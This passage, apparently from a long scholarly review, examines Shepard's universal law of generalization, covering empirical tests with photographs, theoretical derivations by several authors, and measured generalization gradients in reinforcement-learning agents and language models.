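Most of the evidence for the law came from small sets of simple stimuli, partly because the number of pairs grows quickly as stimuli are added. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested it with photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 in each category. They used 214,200 existing judgments of how similar two pictures were, on a scale from 0 to 10, and collected 390,819 judgments about generalisation from 2,406 people in the United States. These participants read that the animal in one picture had a certain enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other picture was to have it too. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could rely on technical knowledge.

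The researchers adjusted the enzyme ratings for differences in how people use a rating scale, averaged them, converted the averages into probabilities and applied Shepard's formula. They then made a four-dimensional map for each category and each kind of judgment. In two-dimensional versions, the animals formed groups such as birds, reptiles and carnivores, while the fruits and vegetables varied by colour across their maps.

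Finally, they fitted four curves to each gradient: an exponential with an adjustable floor (a·e^(−bx) + c), a straight line, a quadratic that could bend either way, and a very flexible smooth curve. The table shows the share of the variation between pairs that each curve explained.

| Judgments | Straight line | Quadratic | Exponential | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, animals | 78% | 85% | 85% | 86% |
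| Similarity, fruits | 44% | 56% | 58% | 58% |
| Similarity, vegetables | 51% | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Generalisation, animals | 50% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Generalisation, fruits | 30% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Generalisation, vegetables | 18% | 19% | 20% | 21% |

The similarity judgments support the law well. The exponential fits clearly better than the straight line, and the flexible curve, with many more parameters, fits almost no better than the exponential. The quadratic is convex in all six cases. In *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization*, Carstensen, Favila and Frankland repeated the analysis of similarity judgments on three further sets of pictures, showing cars, furniture and miscellaneous objects, and found convex gradients in all three.

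The generalisation judgments bear more directly on the law but are less decisive. The exponential explains only about two percentage points more of the variation than a straight line, although with thousands of pairs that difference is statistically reliable. After a correction for noise in the ratings, the exponential's predictions for the animals correlate with the data at 0.951 and the straight line's at 0.946.

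The fitted floors also matter for extrapolation. The simple formula e^(−kd) approaches zero for very different stimuli, whereas the generalisation curves level off towards 0.15 for animals, 0.28 for fruits and 0.38 for vegetables. Some of this difference may come from converting ratings into probabilities, a step that a pigeon's rate of pecking doesn't need. A non-metric map depends only on rank order, so a different conversion that kept the order would leave the map unchanged but could change the curve's shape or its floor.

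Scores from the two kinds of judgment for the same pairs correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Noise accounts for part of this difference. When the researchers split the ratings at random into two halves, the generalisation scores for vegetables correlated at just 0.19 between the halves, and scores this unstable cannot correlate strongly with anything. But people may also weigh a vegetable's features differently when judging its enzymes than when judging its overall likeness, as Marjieh and colleagues suggest. If so, similarity ratings are an imperfect substitute for a test of generalisation, even when both give curves of the same shape.

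### Whether the scaling creates the curve

Yu, Vanpaemel and colleagues' complaint about circular theories seems to apply to Shepard's law too, and it is partly right. Multidimensional scaling places two stimuli far apart because the learner generalises little between them, so generalisation is bound to fall with distance. If no such map fitted the data, the result would be high stress (a measure of poor fit) rather than a rising curve.

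The shape of the fall in generalisation is a separate question. We can imagine two learners and five stimuli, where generalisation depends only on the number of steps between stimuli.

| Steps apart | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The pairs have the same rank order for both learners, so the procedure gives both the same map: five evenly spaced points on a line. Plotted against distance on that map, A's gradient is exponential and B's is a straight line. The difference must come from the data, because the scaling was the same for both learners. Shepard reached the same conclusion from his checks in the 1960s.

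This defence fails when there are very few stimuli, because the same data can then fit curves of opposite shapes. Suppose g is 0.6 for stimuli A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.2 for A and C. If A and C lie at the ends of a line 10 units long, B can be anywhere in the half nearer to A. With B at 1 unit from A, generalisation drops by only 0.1 between 1 and 9 units and then by 0.3 in the last unit. With B at 4.5 units, the curve falls faster at first and then flattens.

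More stimuli leave the map less freedom. Ten stimuli form 45 pairs, while 120 photographs form 7,140. For the photographs, the procedure must match the order of all those pairs by adjusting 480 coordinates. Marjieh and colleagues' large sets are therefore a much stronger answer to the objection than the older evidence. Even some recent tests had used only 10 to 20 stimuli.

It also helps to take the distances from an independent source. Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, derived scales from theory and tested how honeybees generalised to new distances from a landmark and new directions to it. Generalisation followed Shepard's law on both scales. An independent scale avoids circularity, but an error in the theory behind it would distort the curve.

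Choosing between curves that fit almost equally well remains a problem. Chater and Vitányi cite work by In Jae Myung and Mark Pitt showing that standard comparisons can favour a more flexible family of curves regardless of which family produced the data. By their analysis, the exponential does well against one natural alternative, a power curve in which g is proportional to d^(−c). Chater and Vitányi knew of nobody who had applied such methods to the confusion data behind the law.

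### Gradients with rounded peaks

Shepard could attribute the Gaussian gradients that Ghirlanda and Enquist found to the use of physical units on the horizontal axis. Gaussian curves that appear when the axis is psychological distance are harder to explain. Chater and Vitányi refer to large numbers of such data sets from identification experiments, in which people learn a separate response to each of several similar stimuli. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, also notes that exceptions to the exponential pattern are often Gaussian. These results count even against the weaker version of the law, because a Gaussian curve has a rounded peak and so isn't convex near the training stimulus.

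Chater and Vitányi reply that the Gaussian shape may arise because the stimuli are hard to tell apart, while Shepard's law applies when discrimination is not the limiting factor. Suppose, for example, that the true gradient is e^(−d) and that the perceived difference between two stimuli varies randomly from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of one unit. This noise blurs the sharp peak, so the average response at half a unit from the training stimulus is 94% of its maximum, rather than the 61% it would be without noise. Far from the training stimulus, the noise barely changes the shape, and the curves with and without noise both fall by about 63% between three and four units.

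This account is plausible, but researchers could use it to explain away any rounded peak unless they measure discriminability separately, as Yu and colleagues did with people's estimates of circle size. It also raises a problem for the older evidence. Shepard regards generalisation as a decision that two objects may be of the same kind, even when the learner can easily tell them apart. Yet much of his data came from identification experiments, where a wrong response may only mean that someone has confused two stimuli. If confusion tends to produce Gaussian curves, these experiments are not the best way to test the law.

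The results with photographs do not show whether the gradient is exponential or Gaussian. Marjieh and colleagues did not fit a Gaussian, although the exponential did well enough against the flexible curve to suggest that a Gaussian could not have done much better overall. But their sets contained few very similar pairs, and the two shapes differ most at short distances, the part of the gradient that matters for peak shift.

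### Similarity that depends on direction

Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity behaves like distance. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) examined three conditions that any distance must satisfy. First, an object's distance from itself must be the same for all objects and no greater than its distance from any other object. Second, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. Third, the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

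Tversky thought all three conditions doubtful. On the first, people in some recognition experiments identify an object as a different one more often than as itself. On the third, Jamaica resembles Cuba in its location, and Cuba resembled Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia seemed to have nothing in common. Tversky conceded that such examples do not strictly refute the third condition, and most of his evidence was against the second, symmetry.

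In one study, two groups of 77 Israeli students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries. The groups saw each pair in opposite orders, so one group rated how similar Poland was to the USSR and the other how similar the USSR was to Poland. On average, the ratings were higher when the question compared the less prominent country with the more prominent one. Tversky found the same pattern in a task that did not use the phrase "similar to". In this task, 32 people saw two block letters for about a thousandth of a second each and pressed a key to say whether they were identical. One letter of each pair was a standard that the person knew in advance. People mistakenly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was contained in the standard, as F is in E, and 12.4% of the time when it contained the standard.

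In the letter experiment, people judged each pair "same" or "different" and never named a letter. This rules out the simplest version of one defence of the law, that such asymmetries come from a preference for certain responses, which Shepard's formula is meant to cancel. Chater and Vitányi suggest instead that memory quickly loses complex detail, so people mistake complicated things for simple ones more often than the reverse. But their own theory assumes symmetry, so it leaves the problem largely unsolved.

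Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, accept the asymmetry and build it into a more general theory. In it, generalisation from x to y depends on the features they share and those unique to x, but not on those unique to y. Suppose the shared features have a total weight of 3, those unique to x a weight of 1, and those unique to y a weight of 6. Generalisation from x to y is then 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and from y to x it is 3/(3 + 6), or 33%. Generalisation is equal in both directions when the features unique to x have the same total weight as those unique to y. Tenenbaum and Griffiths observe that this holds for the simple spatial stimuli Shepard had in mind, for which similarity tends to be symmetrical.

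If we put 75% and 33% into Shepard's formula, with perfect responses to x and y themselves, g is 50%. That figure summarises the pair fairly but is wrong as a prediction in either direction. This matters in practice because a developer cares about only one direction, from training to use. Tversky thought symmetry held in many contexts and was a useful approximation in many others, but he denied that it could be a universal principle.

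### Stimuli with parts and relations

A point on a map can naturally represent a colour or a tone, but it is less clear that it can represent a bird, a sentence or the plot of *Hamlet* (Chater and Vitányi's example). A bird with a yellow beak and orange claws has the same colours and parts as one with an orange beak and yellow claws, and the two differ only in which part has which colour.

One response is to change the definition of distance. Shepard notes that for objects with separate features, such as having wings or not, distance can be the total weight of the features on which two objects differ, and generalisation should still fall off exponentially. This definition handles lists of features but not, by itself, the relations between them. Chater and Vitányi define distance as the length of the shortest computer program that turns a description of one object into a description of the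 other. A photograph and its negative differ at nearly every point, but a very short program converts one into the other, so they count as close. They derive a version of the law for this distance mathematically rather than from new experiments.

Another response is to count relations as features. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed people a pattern of three shapes and asked which of two other patterns was more similar to it. When the original's three shapes were identical, nine out of ten people chose the other pattern of identical shapes over one that only had the same shape on top. When the original's shapes were all different, eight out of ten chose the pattern with the same shape on top. The survey was informal and very small, but it suggests that whether a relation matters more than a visible part depends on the comparison.

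Marjieh and colleagues' results give some reassurance in practice, because animals have parts and relations, and a four-dimensional map of them still gave an orderly gradient. However, each of their maps covered a single category and a single question. Tenenbaum and Griffiths show how much the question can matter with an example about numbers. If a doctor knows that 60 is a healthy level of some hormone, 51 is a better guess for another healthy level than 50, because it is closer. If a computer accepts numbers according to an unknown mathematical rule and has accepted 60, 50 is the better guess, because it shares more mathematical properties with 60. No single map can put 51 nearer to 60 in the first task and 50 nearer in the second, so anyone who applies the law has to check the map again whenever the task changes.

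## Arguments that the law holds for every learner

The law saves testers little work if they must check it again for every task. A proof that any learner must generalise in this way would make those checks unnecessary. Marjieh and colleagues note that Shepard intended the law to hold for intelligent beings anywhere in the universe. Data from people and pigeons cannot establish this, so the wider claim depends on mathematical arguments, each of which derives the curve from premises about the learner or its world. An argument covers an artificial agent only if its premises hold for that agent.

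### Regions of unknown size

Shepard starts from the idea that things come in kinds. If a berry makes an animal ill, other berries of the same kind will too. Each kind occupies a region of psychological space, which Shepard calls a consequential region because everything in it has the same consequence. The animal knows that the region includes the berry it ate, but not where the region ends. A new berry that closely resembles the one it ate lies inside more of the possible regions than a very different berry does, so it is more likely to be harmful.

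Along a single dimension such as hue, the region is an interval of some length s. Suppose that it contains the training stimulus and is equally likely to lie in any position that does. It then also contains a probe at distance d with probability (s − d)/s, or zero if d is greater than s. An interval four units long, for example, reaches a probe one unit away in three quarters of its possible positions. The learner doesn't know s, so it averages over all lengths, weighting each by a probability density p(s):

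g(d) = ∫_d^∞ p(s) · (s − d)/s ds

For any one length s, the probability (s − d)/s falls in a straight line from 1 at the training stimulus to 0 at distance s, and stays at 0 beyond that. Its slope changes only at s, where the line becomes flat. An average of such lines therefore never steepens with distance, so the gradient g is convex whatever the density p. Equivalently, the second derivative of g is p(d)/d, which is never negative.

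The gradient is exactly exponential only if the density is p(s) = m²se^(−ms). The s in this density cancels the s in the denominator, and the integral comes to e^(−md). Shepard prefers the exponential because of the principle of maximum entropy, under which a learner assumes as little as possible about what it doesn't know. If it knows only that regions have an average length of 1/m, the principle gives the density me^(−ms). A region's chance of including the training stimulus is proportional to its length, so once the learner knows that the region does include it, the density becomes m²se^(−ms).

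Other densities give different curves. In each column of this table, the regions that contain the training stimulus average four units in length.

| Distance of probe | All regions 4 units long | Half 2 units, half 6 units | m²se^(−ms) with m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 37% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| 4 | 0% | 17% | 14% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

If all regions have the same length, the gradient is a straight line until it reaches zero. The formula for the second derivative can also be solved for p, which gives p(s) as s times the second derivative of g at s. Every convex curve that falls from 1 to 0 therefore corresponds to some distribution of lengths. Without the maximum-entropy assumption, Shepard's premises rule out a rounded peak but are consistent with any of these convex curves.

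The maximum-entropy assumption may be unjustified for a trained network. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of short fetching tasks, each of which rewards boxes within a band of hues exactly four units wide, and the band's position changes from task to task. An agent that has learned this regularity should expect the next band to be four units wide. After it finds a single rewarded box in a new task, its expectation of reward for other boxes should fall linearly with their distance in hue from that box, reaching zero at four units.

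Shepard defends the premise with an evolutionary argument. Natural selection favours genes that build in the general facts of the world, because an animal that had to discover them by trial and error might die. If these facts are the same everywhere, the resulting psychological principles could be the same too. But a network usually starts with random weights and acquires its expectations from training, in an environment that its developers may have designed. The evolutionary argument applies to it only as far as that environment resembles the natural world. The argument may apply better to a language model that learns from text about plants, animals and tools than to the hallway agent.

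Shepard also makes the working assumption that the region is connected, so that an apple could change gradually into any other apple and remain an apple throughout. This assumption fails for the computer that accepts numbers by a mathematical rule. When Tenenbaum and Griffiths calculated the gradient around 60 from 33 possible rules, such as "even numbers" and "multiples of ten", the result was jagged. Agents that write software often face similarly uneven consequences, since changing one character can break a program while rewriting a long comment has no effect.

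Even an agent with the right expectations may not produce the right gradient. The formula gives the probability that a probe has the same consequence, not the rate of response. Suppose that the agent earns one point for fetching a suitable box and loses one for fetching an unsuitable one. The policy that earns most is to fetch only the boxes that are more than 50% likely to be suitable. With m = 0.5, the agent would fetch every box within about 1.4 units of the original and none beyond. Its gradient would be a step, even though its expectations followed the law exactly. Reinforcement learning rewards this kind of policy, so the premise that responses match probabilities is especially doubtful for agents trained this way.

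### Several examples and the size principle

Shepard's calculation covers a single training stimulus. Tenenbaum and Griffiths extend it to several by asking how the learner came across them. Under weak sampling, each example arises independently of the region and merely happens to lie inside it. Under strong sampling, someone or something draws the examples from within the region. A region of size |h| then gives each particular example a probability of 1/|h|, and for a region that contains all n examples,

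p(x₁, …, xₙ | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ.

Small regions therefore gain weight relative to large ones, and the advantage grows with every example. Psychologists call this the size principle. Suppose the hallway agent initially considers it equally likely that the rewarded hues form a band two units wide or one ten units wide. If both bands contain all the examples, the probability of the wide band falls to 17% after one example, 4% after two and under 1% after three. Under weak sampling, it would remain at 50%.

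The spread of the examples also affects how far a learner should generalise. A doctor who finds hormone levels of 60, 57 and 52 in three healthy patients has examples that span 8 units, while levels of 60, 50 and 30 span 30 units. If the shortest range containing the examples and a range ten units longer were equally plausible beforehand, the longer one ends up 9% as probable as the shorter one in the first case and 42% as probable in the second. The doctor should therefore generalise further beyond the widely spread examples.

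The gradient around a single example is convex whether the learner assumes weak or strong sampling, provided that the probability of a region doesn't depend on its location. However, the gradient isn't always exponential. If a learner starts from the maximum-entropy density over region lengths with a mean of one unit, weak sampling gives an exponential gradient that falls to 37% at one unit. Strong sampling gives 15% at one unit and 4% at two, whereas an exponential curve that passed through 15% at one unit would fall to about 2% at two.

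In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) report support for the principle across a varied collection of data sets, but they consider its status as a law far from settled. A rival family of models places an exponential gradient around every stored example and adds the gradients together. In these models, extra examples do not naturally narrow generalisation. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) explore differences between the leading models of categorisation and generalisation in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*.

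Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggest that weak sampling suits trial-and-error exploration, while strong sampling suits examples that a learner only observes. By that reasoning, an agent that learns by reinforcement should generalise as weak sampling predicts, and a language model finetuned on chosen examples should generalise as strong sampling predicts. But the usual training algorithms adjust weights to improve a score, without explicitly calculating how likely each region is to produce the examples. Researchers therefore need to test each kind of agent to find out whether twenty red boxes lead to narrower generalisation than three.

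### A network built on the theory

Shepard and Kannappan implemented the theory in a small neural network. Its 20 input units represent an ordered series of 20 stimuli, such as tones of rising pitch. Above them are layers of hidden units, which respond to wider ranges of neighbouring inputs in higher layers. Each hidden unit represents a possible consequential region. Activation weakens by a fixed proportion from one layer to the next. When a response is rewarded, the learning rule strengthens the connection between that response and every active unit, in proportion to the unit's activation.

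A probe evokes the response through the units it shares with the training stimulus. Stimuli that are further apart share units only in higher layers, where activation is weaker. Suppose each layer passes on 80% of its activation and each unit covers one more input than the units in the layer below. Away from the ends of the row, each further step from the training stimulus then reduces the response to 64% of its previous value, because the weakening affects both the learning and the test. In the simulation, training on the tenth stimulus produced an exponential gradient, and further training raised the curve without changing its shape.

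The simulation proves that a network can obey the law, but the exponential form came from the weights its designers chose. If the input units and the next four layers were instead equally active, and higher layers inactive, the response would fall to 67%, 40%, 20% and 7% over the first four steps and then to zero. Shepard and Kannappan justify their weights partly by the maximum-entropy argument, but a network trained in the ordinary way does not have such weights built in.

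Their other simulations examine how the response changes as evidence accumulates. Rewarding the twelfth stimulus as well as the tenth produced a second peak. Presenting the ninth without reward then made the curve drop sharply at that boundary. When all 20 stimuli were presented and only five adjacent ones were rewarded, the network's response approached 1 for those five and 0 for the rest. The theory therefore predicts a plateau with steep sides for an agent trained on many rewarded and unrewarded hues. Finding one would not refute Shepard's law, which covers only a single training stimulus.

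In the last simulation, training could also change the connections between the input and hidden units. The network learned ten different responses to the same five stimuli, one after another, with 400 rounds of training for each. It then learned a new response to one of the five. The gradient for this response fell more steeply at the old boundaries. Repeated tasks therefore altered the psychological space, though much more slowly than the network learned the individual responses. Any agent that has met the same boundaries many times may have a similarly distorted space, which would undermine the premise that a region is equally likely to lie anywhere.

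### Distance as the length of a program

Chater and Vitányi do not use kinds or regions. They define the distance D(a, b) between two objects as K(b | a) + K(a | b), where K(b | a) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces b when given a. Their main premise is that some program could calculate the learner's response probabilities, or at least approximate them increasingly well.

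The derivation uses a connection between probability and code length. An efficient code can name an outcome with a probability of 1/8 in 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 in 10 bits. One way to produce the response for b from the stimulus a is therefore to describe the learner's probabilities and then name the response in this code. The shortest program cannot be longer than that, which means that

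Pr(b | a) ≤ 2^(K(Pr) − K(b | a)),

where K(Pr) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities. For almost all responses, there is also no much shorter way to name them than this code, so Pr(b | a) is at least about 2^(−K(b | a)). Chater and Vitányi put both bounds into Shepard's formula for g. They conclude that g is proportional to 2^(−D/2), up to a constant factor, for almost all pairs of objects.

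Any neural network that runs on a computer satisfies the computability premise. This argument therefore applies to more artificial learners than any other in this group, but its constant factor makes the result nearly useless for predicting what a particular learner will do. The factor can be as large as 2^(K(Pr)), where K(Pr) is in effect the length of a complete description of the learner. An image of 100 by 100 points with three 8-bit colour values takes 240,000 bits, so a program that produces one such image from another need be only slightly longer than that. A direct description of a network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits. A program that recreated the training might be shorter, but it would still have to contain the simulated hallway and the training code. If K(Pr) exceeds K(b | a), the upper bound on the probability is greater than 1 and rules nothing out.

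The restriction to "almost all" pairs is a further difficulty, because a tester usually wants to know about a few closely related stimuli. We also generally cannot calculate the distance, since someone may always discover a shorter program. Chater and Vitányi say that their result concerns how often learners confuse items. They treat why similar items tend to share properties as a different and much harder question, which Shepard, and Tenenbaum and Griffiths, set out to answer.

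### Errors under limited capacity

Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derives the curve from the cost of mistakes. Perception, on this account, is a channel that can transmit only a limited amount of information, so some errors are unavoidable. An efficient channel makes costly errors less often than cheap ones. If L(x, y) is the cost of perceiving y when the stimulus is x, a standard result of information theory gives the best possible channel as

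p(y | x) = q(y) · e^(sL(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here q(y) is the overall frequency with which the channel produces y, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and s is a negative number. If we put these probabilities into Shepard's formula for g, q and Z cancel. When the loss is the same for mistaking x for y as for mistaking y for x, and is zero for correct perception, the formula simplifies to g = e^(sL(x, y)).

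The result is exponential in the loss assigned to an error. It gives Shepard's version of the law, which is exponential in psychological distance, only with the further assumption that loss is proportional to that distance. If the loss is the square of the distance, g = e^(sd²), a Gaussian curve. Many networks learn by minimising squared errors, so even a perfectly efficient one might not follow Shepard's version.

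Sims fitted the theory to nine published experiments in which people identified tastes, colours, consonants and other stimuli. The predicted curves differed from the data by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Sims inferred the costs from the same confusions that the curves describe, so this close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The theory's predictions about slope and symmetry are a harder test.

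The value of s should depend on how much information gets through. In an experiment with consonants at six levels of background noise, the slopes closely followed the values Sims calculated from the information rate. Under the theory, errors can also be asymmetrical if the penalties for them are. In an experiment on loudness, people earned points for correct answers and lost points for mistakes. The inferred penalties were symmetrical when people lost the same number of points for every mistake, and clearly asymmetrical when they lost more for overestimates than for underestimates.

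Sims also analysed JPEG, a common method of compressing photographs. It discards fine detail, so a pixel often comes out slightly different from the original. Sims counted these changes as confusions between pixel values and plotted them against the average squared error on the scale that JPEG uses. The gradient was again approximately exponential. JPEG has no kinds to infer and learns nothing from experience, so an exponential curve of confusions does not by itself show that a system does either of these things.

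A trained network has finite capacity, but the argument also requires it to use that capacity efficiently for the loss function in question. Training may fall short of the best solution, or leave the network with far more capacity than the task needs. Like Chater and Vitányi, Sims explains why an agent confuses stimuli, but not why it responds the same way to hues it can tell apart.

### The choice of scale

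Frank thinks that all these arguments contain more than they need. On this view, the exponential curve follows from a property that any reasonable scale of measurement should have. Adding a constant to every value should make no important difference, just as we can record the same temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which place zero at different points. Frank expresses this shift invariance as

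f(x + α) = κ_α · f(x),

where f is the response, x is the position on the perceptual scale, α is the size of the shift, and κ_α depends on α but not on x. Moving any given distance along the scale therefore multiplies the response by the same factor, wherever the move begins. Among smooth curves that fall with distance, only the exponential behaves in this way.

Frank adds two more invariances. Multiplying the scale by a constant, as when we switch from metres to feet, should also leave the pattern unchanged, which relates the slope to the average value on the scale. If the scale is a sum of squared differences on several dimensions, and all directions in that space are equivalent, the curve is a Gaussian when plotted against ordinary distance. This would accommodate the Gaussian gradients from identification experiments, including those of Nosofsky (1988). A tester therefore cannot use invariance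 alone to predict which of the two shapes will appear.

The analogy with temperature is not enough to justify Frank's equation. We can move the zero of a thermometer, but this doesn't determine how a response changes with temperature. Learner B's gradient in the earlier comparison fell in a straight line, from 80% at one step to 20% at four, and it would still do so if we numbered the steps from another starting point. But it violates the equation, because the response at the second step is 75% of the response at the first, while the response at the fourth is only 50% of the response at the third. Frank proves that shift invariance and the exponential form imply each other, so anyone who assumes shift invariance for a new agent is already assuming the exponential form.

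Measuring distance by −ln g makes the equation true of this learner, because any falling curve becomes exponential on that scale. The four probes then lie at 0.22, 0.51, 0.92 and 1.61. Distances on this scale no longer add along the line, since four equal steps of 0.22 would put the last probe at 0.89 rather than 1.61. The law is a substantive claim about a learner only if the scale must also meet another condition, such as the consistent distances between pairs of stimuli that multidimensional scaling requires.

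Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, extends the approach to the common probability distributions and to parts of physics and evolutionary biology, though he calls the broader claims conjectures. In his account, the same invariance produces different families of curves, depending on how the invariant scale relates to the measured quantity. A tester does not know how the measured quantity relates to the perceptual scale.

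These arguments reveal less about a learner the more learners they cover. Shepard's theory applies only to learners that deal with kinds in a certain way, but for those learners we can infer from the gradient what they assume about the sizes of the kinds. Sims's theory also covers JPEG, and lets us infer how heavily errors are penalised and the capacity of the channel. Chater and Vitányi's covers anything a computer can simulate, but reveals almost nothing about a particular network. Frank accepts this consequence, and doubts that any single mechanism could explain such a widespread pattern. If pigeons, people and a compression algorithm can all produce the curve for different reasons, finding it in an agent does little to identify how the agent learns.

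### Finite resolution

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) look for a universal limit on performance instead of a universal curve in *Bound by semanticity*. In their generalisation task, a learner meets two stimuli and a probe, and has to say which stimulus is closer to the probe. In their identification task, the probe is identical to one of the stimuli, and the learner has to say which. The learner chooses each stimulus with a probability proportional to that stimulus's similarity to the probe. A learner with a perfectly precise exponential gradient could do almost perfectly at both tasks if the gradient were steep enough.

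Real systems cannot compare very small similarities precisely. Nurisso and colleagues therefore introduce a resolution ε, the distance beyond which everything looks equally dissimilar. In their simplest case, similarity is 1 within that distance and 0 outside it. Let b be the proportion of all stimuli that lie within ε of a probe. The probabilities of a correct answer in the two tasks are then

p_S = ½ + b − b² for generalisation, and p_I = 1 − b/2 for identification.

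Both formulas come from counting the cases in which the learner has to guess. In identification, the wrong stimulus also lies within range with probability b, and the learner then guesses and is right half the time. In generalisation, exactly one of the two stimuli lies within range with probability 2b(1 − b), and the learner correctly chooses it, but otherwise it guesses.

| Proportion within range (b) | Generalisation correct | Identification correct |
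|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 63% |

Up to b = 0.5, a wider range improves generalisation but worsens identification. Above 0.5, both get worse. The relation between the two scores is the same for any space in which b is equal for all probes. If some parts of the space are more crowded than others, the generalisation score falls by the variance of b. Noise lowers both scores. For example, if stimuli outside the range have a similarity of 0.1 instead of 0, the two scores of 75% fall to 70%.

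Handling several stimuli at once is harder still. With n stimuli to choose from, the probability of correct identification is

p_I = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb),

which for large n is close to 1/(nb). At b = 0.5, it falls from 75% with two stimuli to 47% with four and 25% with eight. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this explains why both people and large neural networks struggle with many objects at once. Their theory leaves out representations that combine simpler parts, such as the grammar of a sentence, so it may not apply to learners that can use such combinations to keep objects apart.

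They tested the theory first in a very small network that squeezed 50 stimuli through 10 hidden units. The stimuli were evenly spaced around a circle, and the network learned to judge which of three was closest to a probe. Its similarity function fell in roughly a straight line with distance and then stayed at zero, because the network's output units turn negative values into zero. For such a function on a circle, the formulas become

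p_S = ½ + b − (3/2 − ln 2)b² and p_I = 1 − (1 − ln 2)b,

and they matched the trained network well. Both scores rose early in training. Later the range narrowed, so identification went on improving while generalisation declined. When the stimuli lay on a line segment, whose ends make the space uneven, generalisation was worse, as the theory predicts.

This straight line is direct evidence against the idea that any trained network will generalise exponentially. The researchers plotted it against distances they had defined rather than a map inferred from the network's behaviour. But the stimuli were evenly spaced and the task treated them all alike, so such a map would probably space them evenly too. The training objective determined the shape of the curve, since when the same architecture learned only to reproduce its inputs, its similarity function was close to a single spike, with small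 random values elsewhere.

Larger networks showed a similar trade-off. Nurisso and colleagues finetuned an image-recognition network on photographs of birds, varying the weight given to naming the species and to judging which of two species was more closely related to a third. The more weight they gave to relatedness, the better the network generalised and the worse it identified species. Two models that process both images and text had to identify which of four shapes was nearest to a red cross. Each model's accuracy declined beyond a certain distance, which differed between the two.

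Three language models of roughly two to seven billion parameters answered questions about which of two people was born closer to a given year. Their accuracy also fell as that year moved away from the two birth years, with an apparent resolution of about 70 to 80 years. Under a pure exponential gradient, accuracy would stay constant once the given year was later than both birth years, because the difference between the two distances, and therefore the ratio of the similarities, would stop changing. For example, if the birth years are 1580 and 1620 and similarity falls by a factor of e every 75 years, the model should choose correctly 63% of the time whether the given year is 1640 or 1880. If every similarity also includes a constant 0.05 of noise, the figures are 62% for 1640 and 54% for 1880. Nurisso and colleagues found that an exponential with such a floor resembled the models' behaviour.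 The floor violates Frank's shift invariance, because equal steps no longer reduce similarity by equal proportions.

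## Gradients measured in reinforcement-learning agents and vision models

Nurisso and colleagues' small network produced a straight line where Shepard's law predicts an exponential curve, so testers have to measure an agent's gradient to know it. Dsouza's *Examining gradients of generalization in RL agents*, which also produced the hallway agent, put reinforcement-learning agents through Shepard's whole procedure to test whether they follow the same law as people and pigeons.

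### From hues to pole lengths

Dsouza used four simple environments. In MiniGrid, the agent crosses a small grid to reach a coloured tile, and both start in random places. In the MiniWorld hallway, it has a first-person view of a box at the far end. In Lunar Lander, it steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and in CartPole, it keeps a pole upright by pushing its cart left or right.

Dsouza trained all the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Dsouza used five random seeds, ran each policy for 100 episodes (complete attempts at the task) and recorded the mean reward. The tile and the box varied in hue, in nine steps from red to green, and in saturation, from 0 to 100%. In another experiment, a large key replaced the box and turned through 180 degrees, and the agent saw only shades of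 grey so it could not rely on colour. The landing pad moved to either side on flattened ground, and the spacecraft always started directly above it. Dsouza then applied Shepard's formula to the results, made a map by non-metric scaling and plotted generalisation against distance on the map.

Agents are easier to test than pigeons in one way, because a tester can freeze an agent's weights during the probes. The agent then learns nothing from the test, however long it lasts, whereas a pigeon that gets no reward eventually stops pecking.

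| Environment | Feature varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grids and hallway | Hue and saturation of the goal | Stretched exponential curve |
| Hallway | Orientation of the key | Roughly straight line against the angle, with wide scatter |
| Lunar Lander | Position of the landing pad | Better generalisation from left to right than from right to left |
| CartPole | Length of the pole | Better generalisation from long to short than from short to long |

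A stretched exponential has the form g(d) = e^(−(d/s)^β), where s sets the width and the exponent β sets the shape. It is Shepard's curve when β = 1 and a Gaussian when β = 2.

| Distance (d/s) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 78% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 61% | 78% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 24% | 14% | 2% |

"Stretched" usually means an exponent below 1, which gives a steep early fall and a long tail. But Dsouza describes agents that generalise to some extent and then drop off sharply, which fits an exponent above 1. A curve with an exponent above 1 has a rounded top, so it would violate even the weaker, convex version of the law, though it would make peak shift more likely.

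The way a screen encodes colour could produce a gradient with a flat top. Only the green channel changes between red and yellow, and only the red channel changes between yellow and green. An agent might detect the box by its red channel alone, as some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents seem to have relied on one channel. If the nine hues are evenly spaced, this agent could not tell the first five apart, and the signal would weaken only over the last four, so its gradient would be flat and then fall.

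### Neutral features

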